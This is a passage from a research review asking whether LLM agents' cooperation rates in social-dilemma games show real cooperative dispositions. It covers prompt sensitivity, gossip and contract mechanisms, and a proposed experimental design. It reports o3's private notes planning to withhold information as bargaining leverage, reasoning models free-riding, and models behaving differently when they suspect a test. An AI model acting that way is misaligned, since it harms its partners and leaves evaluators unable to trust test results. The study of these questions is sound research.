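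Without gossip, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never gave. With gossip, a discount factor of 0.99 and no fixed end, they gave in 69% to 100% of rounds, but in at most 2% when they knew which round was last. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never gave when the discount factor was 0.1. With gossip, GPT-4o mini still gave 96% of the time in games with a known last round, and always gave at a discount factor of 0.1.

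*CoopEval* compared several such mechanisms in four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. Six models played in every possible combination, with three repeats of each. The percentages below are shares of the possible gain from full cooperation.

Without any mechanism, the models averaged 7%. Playing repeatedly with the same partners raised this to 59%. When the models changed partners each round but could see their new partners' past behaviour, they averaged only 32%, and adding information about those partners' past partners lowered this to 23%.

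The other two mechanisms did better. The mediator, which averaged 70%, is a program that players can let decide for them. Everyone knows its plan, which might be to cooperate only if all the players have handed over their decisions. Contracts averaged 80%. They let players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing. If a contract makes a lone defector pay its partner 2 points, the defector finishes with 1 and the partner with 2. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does. The high score for contracts therefore shows that models can often find and accept a deal that removes the dilemma, but not that they would make a sacrifice for the group.

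Information about strangers seems to have helped more in the donation game than in *CoopEval*. One reason may be that a donation is worth five times its cost, compared with twice in *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* also mixed different models and gave agents records of past actions instead of messages. The form of the information could matter, because cooperation fell sharply when Zhu and colleagues replaced gossip with a 1 or 0 without telling agents what the digits meant.

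### What comes from the model and what from the rules

The table summarises the games. The results are not on a common scale, so they cannot rank the games or the models.

| Game | Cost of cooperating | Channel | Instruction given to agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods with optional sanctions, *Corrupted by Reasoning* | 0.77 of each token if all seven share a pool | No messages; rewards and punishments in one group | No goal stated | Conventional models never free-rode; o1-mini and o1-preview often did |
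| Three-player public goods, Huynh and colleagues | 6.3, 3.3 or 0.3 points out of 10 | No messages; full history | Cooperative or selfish personality | Cooperation rose with the multiplier and nearly vanished with a selfish personality |
| Collective-risk dilemma, Huynh and colleagues | 20 of 40 units for an equal share | No messages; full history | No goal, or own cash only | Four of five models contributed about the same at every risk above zero |
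| Network prisoner's dilemma, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues | 3 units per cooperating neighbour | No messages; neighbours' last choices and payoffs | Maximise own earnings | One model's average resembled people's, but its reactions did not |
| Repeated trust game, Zhu and colleagues | Investor risks what it sends; responder gives up what it returns | Public gossip or none | Maximise own long-term payoff | Gossip raised investment for six of eight models |
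| Four dilemmas, *CoopEval* | For example, 1 point in the prisoner's dilemma and half a point in public goods | Depends on the mechanism | Maximise own points | Newer models nearly always defected without a mechanism; contracts helped most |

When different models play under the same rules and prompt, differences in their behaviour can come from the models, as with Grok's overpayment in the collective-risk dilemma. If researchers change only one feature and the same model then behaves differently, as when they added the goal about cash, that feature is probably the cause. But two rows of the table usually differ in the rules, the prompt and the models at once, so it is hard to tell which of these explains a difference in results.

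GPT-4o never free-rode in the sanctioning game, but it did so about 80% of the time in *CoopEval*'s public goods game. The model is nominally the same, so differences in the rules and prompts probably explain most of the change. But *CoopEval* had no sanctions, ran only one round and told agents to maximise their points, and any of these differences could have increased free riding.

Another problem with comparing reasoning and conventional models is that studies classify them differently. Zhu and colleagues count Qwen3-235B-Instruct as a reasoning model, while the collective-risk study describes its version of Qwen3-235B as having no thinking mode.

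Across the studies, models generally responded to other players, usually by cooperating less with those who did not cooperate. In *CoopEval*, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. In the donation game, agents gave less to one that always defected as its reputation spread. In the collective-risk dilemma, however, Qwen contributed more when its partners contributed nothing.

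The studies differ on how much models respond to incentives. Models responded to the multiplier in the three-player game, and many responded to the discount factor in the donation game, but most hardly responded to the size of the risk in the collective-risk dilemma. This may be because the target of 120 units suggests an obvious rule, contributing 2 units every round, which a model can follow without considering the risk. Deleting the prompt's two hints about equal shares did not reduce contributions, but a model can still work out the equal share from the target. The studies also used different models, which could explain the difference equally well.

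The results also differ on what happens when users switch to the models that earn most. In *CoopEval*'s simulations, switching raised the average to 99–100% of the possible gain under repetition, mediation and contracts. In the collective-risk dilemma, switching within a single group of six favoured Qwen, which contributed least relative to its partners, and made the group less likely to reach the target. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, switching favoured Gemini at moderate and high risks.

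### The same models in several games

Three of these studies tested the same models in more than one game: *CoopEval*, the three-player study and the gossip study. The gossip study provides the most direct check of whether cooperation carries over from one game to another. Besides the donation and trust games, Zhu and colleagues ran a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners and a market in which sellers can pay more to make a better product. The table ranks the eight models within each game when gossip was available, with 1 for the most cooperative. The rankings are based on how often agents gave in the donation game or cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, the share of money they invested in the trust game, and the share of products in the market that were high quality.

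| Model | Donation | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1= |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 2= | 2 | 8 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 2= | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 4= | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4= | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 6 | 4 | 7= | 1= |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 | 7= | 7 |

The models rank in a similar order in the donation game and the trust game, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means no relationship. But the correlation between the donation game and the market is only 0.29, which is too low to distinguish from chance with eight models. Many of the averages also have large standard errors, so models with neighbouring ranks could easily swap places in another set of runs.

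GPT-4o mini and Kimi-K2 account for most of the mismatch. The donation and prisoner's dilemma prompts call the choices "cooperate" and "defect", while sellers in the market choose high or low quality. GPT-4o mini may have responded partly to the word "cooperate", but that would not explain why it ranked second in the trust game, where players choose amounts of money.

None of these studies included DayTrader. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model that used CollabSim's pool much in groups of three without the page of advice. In the gossip study's games, it ranked anywhere from fourth to last.

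## Can a cooperation rate be read as a cooperative disposition?

A cooperation rate describes what an agent did in one game, while a disposition is a tendency that should also appear in untested situations. To infer a disposition from a rate, researchers have to rule out several other explanations for the agent's choices.

There are good reasons to treat a cooperation rate as evidence of a disposition. An agent in a repeated game has to act, not just describe how it would act, and each choice affects what the players earn and how its partners treat it afterwards. The experimenter also controls the rules, the information and sometimes the partners. If two models keep behaving differently over many sessions under identical conditions, the difference must come from the models.

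In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had three older models play 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners, with 702 games for each model. Claude 3.5 cooperated in 56.8% of rounds and GPT-4o in 42.9%. With that many games and the same mix of partners for both models, neither chance nor a difference in partners is likely to explain the gap.

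A disposition can also depend on circumstances. The models in that experiment cooperated more with generous partners than with extortionate ones. A cooperative person may likewise stop lending to someone who never repays. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, distinguish changes that matter to the behaviour under study from changes that should not. A cooperative agent can reasonably respond to its partners' conduct or to what it stands to lose by cooperating. But if an agent cooperates when its instructions are in a paragraph and defects when they are in a list, its cooperation rate is poor evidence of any general tendency.

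### Following instructions

An agent that invests privately in CollabSim may just be following its prompt, which includes an instruction to pursue personal profit. Researchers can test this by changing or removing that goal. In the collective-risk dilemma, adding a goal about the agent's own cash nearly eliminated Claude's contributions when there was no risk of disaster.

Zaman and colleagues varied the instructions in five steps, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, and ran 18 public goods games per model at each step. Gemini 3.1 Pro withheld 99.7% of its tokens under the most permissive wording, while Llama 3.3 withheld 42% even under the strictest wording. Claude Opus 4.7's contributions changed least with the wording. How much a model's cooperation changes with its instructions may therefore be a more stable property than its cooperation rate under any one set of instructions.

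A model given no goal has to infer one from the rest of the prompt, so leaving the goal out does not make the prompt neutral. A description of an investment game already suggests making money. It is safer to run the game with several versions of the prompt, such as one that sets the agent's own balance as the goal, one that sets the group's total and one that states no goal, and to report the results for each separately.

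Obedience also cannot fully explain a cooperation rate, because an agent told to maximise profit can follow that instruction by cooperating or by defecting. Ye and colleagues' results show how differently a model can act on the same goal.

### When only the wording changes

Ye and colleagues had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 3 points each and two defectors 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Both agents had the persona of a strategic player who maximises long-term payoff and looks for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a short paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and also varied the game's description and the format of the game history.

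The table gives the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions. Each version had 30 runs, and an asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
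| Format of the history | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0% when it was written as a list. Part of the effect may come from a difference in emphasis, since the list gives "Stay strategic and competitive" its own line, while the paragraph mentions staying competitive only at the end of a sentence. But few researchers would expect such a small edit to turn nearly complete cooperation into mostly defection.

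Changing the paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against scripted partners, compared with 75 points when two copies played each other. If one copy becomes slightly more inclined to defect, the other may retaliate, which gives the first a reason to defect again. Claude and Gemini also shifted more when playing copies of themselves, while DeepSeek shifted slightly less. CollabSim's groups also consist entirely of copies of one model, so their scores may exaggerate small differences in how agents read the prompt.

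Other experiments found similar effects. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), agents playing a prisoner's dilemma receive a score for how similar they are to their partner. Replacing "similar" with "different" and reversing the score made the agents less cooperative, even though they received the same information.

*The Memory Curse* varied how much of the game's history the model could see. When it answered without reasoning first, Llama 4 Scout cooperated at least 99.9% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, whatever the length of the history. In the trust game, its rate was 9.8% with no history, 54.0% with the shortest history and 10.2% with the longest. It's hard to see a strategy in that pattern, though more information can be a good reason for a model to change its choices.

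Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, tested seven models on dilemmas played only once. In one, each of four players takes up to 30 tokens from a shared resource. The researchers filled in a number in advance and told the model in one of four ways that it could choose another. The same model could follow the filled-in number under one wording and almost ignore it under another. The researchers conclude that the tendency to follow it is a property of the prompt and model together, not of the model alone.

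Some results are less sensitive to wording. *Corrupted by Reasoning* replaced the technical description of its public goods game with a story about a community project. Llama 3.3's average contribution barely changed, from 93.5% of its tokens to 94.0%. The paper reports no significant change in the core behaviours, although o1-mini's rate of free riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Only one run used the new wording. Llama was still far more cooperative than o1-mini, so a ranking of models may stay the same across wordings even when the rates change.

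Zaman and colleagues also wrote two new versions of the instructions for each of two other tasks, bargaining and sales. The effect of moving from strict to permissive instructions stayed within 20% of its original size, and the models' ranking did not change. The researchers did not run this check on the public goods game. Sensitivity to wording thus varies by task and model, so researchers have to measure it in each game.

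### Telling inability from unwillingness

An agent may also fail to cooperate because it misunderstands the payoffs or plays badly. CollabSim's GPT-5.5 agents, for instance, seem to have missed many chances to invest.

De Melo and colleagues checked for misunderstanding with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns a higher payoff whatever the partner does. Even a selfish player should always cooperate in this game, so a model that defects has probably misread it. The older models did not reliably cooperate, but the newer ones (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) almost always did, which makes confusion a less likely reason for their defections in the prisoner's dilemma.

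Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, went further by removing the conflict of interest. Ten copies of a model play 20 rounds. Together they hold 100 pieces of information, and each agent always has two tasks that need four pieces each. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces to others and submit finished tasks. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps its own copy. An agent earns money only from its own tasks, but the prompt instructs every agent to cooperate and to maximise the whole system's revenue.

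The best policy is to request every missing piece, send whatever others request and submit at once. A program that follows it completes about 204 tasks. The models completed between 6% and 79% of that number, and their scores barely correlated with general capability (0.16 across eight models).

To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program makes all the necessary requests, so a low score suggests that agents are not sending what they could. In the other, the program answers every request truthfully, so a low score suggests that agents are failing to request pieces or submit tasks. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the best policy's total, averaged over five runs.

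| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

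Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o3 both did badly when none of their actions were automated, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared pieces readily but was poor at requesting them or submitting tasks. By contrast, o3 could request pieces and submit tasks almost perfectly, yet it completed few tasks even when the program made every request for it.

The agents' private notes support the same conclusion. The researchers found explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage in 39.3% of o3's notes and in none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. Paying senders $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of a task's value, nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

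The method is less convincing for o3-mini, which Yadav and colleagues also classify as unwilling. With nothing automated, it answered 94.6% of requests truthfully and completed half the possible tasks. Automating the requests should have helped it, but its score fell to 17.2%. Perhaps the agents couldn't cope with so many requests, or they behaved differently when they no longer had to ask for favours themselves. Either way, the low score reflects more than o3-mini's willingness to share.

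It is also unclear why o3 is unwilling to help. In its notes, o3 describes trades and bargaining chips, although the game has no market, so it may have misunderstood the game and then bargained competently. Spelling out the best policy raised its output by 83%, which fits that explanation, though it still completed less than a third of the possible tasks. An agent that withholds help because it sees every exchange as a negotiation is still uncooperative in practice, but a clearer description of the game might change its behaviour more easily than if it wanted the others to fail.

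The same approach would work in DayTrader. The program could invest a fixed $100 for each agent in every round, so that the agent chooses only between private and group investment. Missed turns and small stakes would then not affect the result.

### Recognising the game or the test

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the prisoner's dilemma, so a model may reproduce what people usually write about the game instead of responding to the payoffs. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found direct evidence of similar behavior in games of 50 rounds. When asked for an action without reasoning, three older open-weight models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) cooperated in every round of every run.

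The constant cooperation persisted when the researchers removed the game's name and rescaled the payoffs, but it disappeared when they replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels. In 48 randomly generated games with neutral wording, no model cooperated consistently in any dilemma. Step-by-step reasoning also made Llama-3-70B defect almost all the time.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also estimated how likely a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, which usually defects, was to cooperate after each of its 32 layers of processing. Defection was more likely for about the first three quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95%, but the last layer reduced it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B, the final probability was 82%. By adjusting the smaller model's internal activity in one direction, they could move it from certain defection to near-certain cooperation.

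The pattern depends on the words used for the two actions, so it seems closer to a learned response to the word "cooperate" than to a cooperative disposition based on concern for the other player.

Newer models may behave differently, but Ye and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this because all three of its descriptions of the game kept the word "cooperate". DayTrader's prompt offers "private" and "group" investments, which are less loaded terms but still not neutral. Neutral labels alone are not enough. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the actions blue and yellow, but its prompt also describes the model as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy.

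A model might also cooperate because it suspects that someone is testing it. How often models voice this suspicion varies with the test. Such statements were extremely rare in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) but frequent among the characters that models played in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026). These counts are only a lower bound on how often models suspect a test, since a model can do so without mentioning it.

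Models can behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic research that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's expressed awareness of being in a test, which in some cases made the model more likely to take harmful actions. Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure such awareness in their public goods game. Asking agents about it during play could plant the idea, so researchers would do better to search the logs afterwards for signs of it and compare behaviour in the game with behaviour in a more realistic task that has the same incentives.

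### What kind of trust the payoff measures

Even if an agent understands the game, ignores irrelevant wording and does not suspect a test, its cooperation rate may measure something narrower than trust. Riegelsberger, Sasse and McCarthy made this objection in 2003 to experiments with people. In DayTrader and similar dilemmas, everyone moves at the same time, so a single investment reflects both whether a player will take a risk on the others and whether that player will exploit them. In ordinary life, one person often acts first, for example by paying a deposit, and the other then chooses whether to honour that trust.

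They recommend three remedies. The first is to use trust games in which players move in turn, so that the amount the first player sends reflects trust and the share the second returns reflects trustworthiness. This distinction matters because group discussion in the 2015 Facebook experiment made people send more without measurably changing the share receivers returned. The other two are to collect qualitative data, such as what players say about their decisions, and to run longer studies, since trust often takes time to develop.

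The 2002 DayTrader results partly answer the objection, because groups that earned more also gave one another higher trust ratings. But the correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation between groups, and players gave the ratings after the game.

A model's self-report may not be good evidence of a cooperative disposition, because the model writes its answer from the same text that guided its choice. Chen and colleagues already have agents assess their partners' intentions after each action, so a question about trust would be easy to add. But if the record shows 20 rounds of mutual contribution, "I trust my partners" may be only a fair summary of it. People's ratings have a similar weakness, though people can also draw on feelings they did not express in the game.

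Questioning an agent can also change its behaviour, which is why De Melo and colleagues collected explanations in separate runs. A self-report would be more useful if it predicted something that the record of moves did not. Before a round, researchers could ask an agent how much it trusts each partner, then test whether the answer predicts its next investment better than its previous investments do. They could also check whether two agents with the same record but different reported trust respond differently to an unexpected defection.

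Researchers can also observe trust without asking about it. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, where an agent no longer checks every move once its partner has cooperated enough. In the paper's models of evolving strategies, reduced monitoring allows more cooperation when checking is costly and the temptation to defect is high. DayTrader could charge agents a few dollars to see who invested what. An agent that contributes but pays to check every round is cooperating without much trust. Chen and colleagues' agents can observe one another's actions without paying, so their current results cannot be used to distinguish trusting cooperation from closely monitored cooperation.

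### When cooperation harms someone else

A high cooperation rate is not always desirable. In DayTrader, contributing harms nobody, because the pool affects only the players in the group. But in a market, sellers can cooperate at the expense of buyers.

Suppose the two circle specialists in CollabSim's Shape Factory each have one circle that cost $15 to make, and can make another for the same. A buyer needs two circles and could make them itself for $40 each. If both sellers ask $39, the buyer takes one circle from each, and each seller gains $24. If one seller asks $30 while the other still asks $39, the first sells two circles and gains $30, and the other gains nothing. If both ask $30, each sells one circle and gains $15.

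This is a prisoner's dilemma between the sellers. Each does better by cutting its price whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cuts than if both do. A measure that counts the high price as cooperation would give the sellers a perfect score for keeping it, even though their extra $18 comes entirely from the buyer, who pays $78 instead of $60. An agent that kept such an agreement for 30 rounds would show patience, reliability and trust in its partner, the same qualities that DayTrader rewards.

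Whether a cooperative disposition is good therefore depends on whom the cooperation harms. A more useful trait would be a tendency to cooperate when it benefits everyone affected and to refuse when it harms outsiders. A cooperation rate from a game without outsiders cannot show whether a model has this tendency. Researchers could add an outsider to DayTrader by having the pool take some of its profit from a fourth player who has no say, then see whether contributions fall.

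### A design that could support the claim

An experiment would support a claim about a cooperative disposition only if it showed that a model's behaviour stays the same under irrelevant changes, responds sensibly to relevant ones and predicts what the model does elsewhere. DayTrader is a reasonable starting point because its rules are simple and easy to alter.

The prompt should give the two investments neutral names, such as Fund A and Fund B, and vary their order. Researchers could draw each session's wording and layout at random from a set of versions with the same content, so that the average does not depend on one phrase. They should report both the average cooperation rate and how much it varies between versions. They should vary the goal separately, because the model is supposed to respond to a change in the goal.

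Before playing, a copy of the agent should work out what each player would earn in a few examples, including one where it contributes alone. Two control games would test whether the agents use that knowledge. With three players and a multiplier of 9 instead of 3, each dollar contributed returns $3 to the contributor, so even a selfish agent should contribute. With a multiplier of 1, a contribution leaves both the contributor and the group worse off than a private investment would, so an agent that still contributes is probably doing so out of habit or because of a word in the prompt.

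In the main game, each model should first play with scripted partners, so that a small difference between models does not grow through mutual retaliation. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* lists 13 suitable strategies for cooperation games. They include always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat, tit for tat that forgives one defection in ten, and never cooperating again after a single defection. A model disposed to reciprocate would contribute a lot with partners that always cooperate and little with partners that always defect. Groups of real agents could then play, with and without discussion.

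Each condition needs many sessions. Ye and colleagues ran 30, and de Melo and colleagues ran 39. If half of a model's groups settle into full cooperation and half into none, the estimated cooperation rate has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points with 30 sessions and about 10 with 100. Thirty sessions are enough to distinguish a model that nearly always cooperates from one that rarely does, but not to rank models with similar rates.

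The same models should also play games with a different structure, such as a trust game with turns, a version of Yadav and colleagues' game in which helping is free, and a market where cooperation can harm buyers. Zaman and colleagues' results give reason to expect that the models' cooperation rankings will differ between games. Their study ranked six models by how much each manipulated others in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055. If cooperation rankings are equally unstable, the claim that a model has a general cooperative disposition fails, although the model might still have a stable tendency within one type of game.

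The last step is to predict behaviour in a real task. Researchers could have agents share a software project in which each has its own assignment but can spend time fixing a fault that is blocking another agent. They would publish their prediction of which models will help before running the test.

Zaman and colleagues used this approach with a sixth task, sorting email, and all three of their main predictions came true. These were about which features of the task would matter most, not which models would behave best. To support a claim about disposition, the game scores should predict how the models rank by behavior, and do so better than the models' general ability or their answers when asked directly whether they would help.
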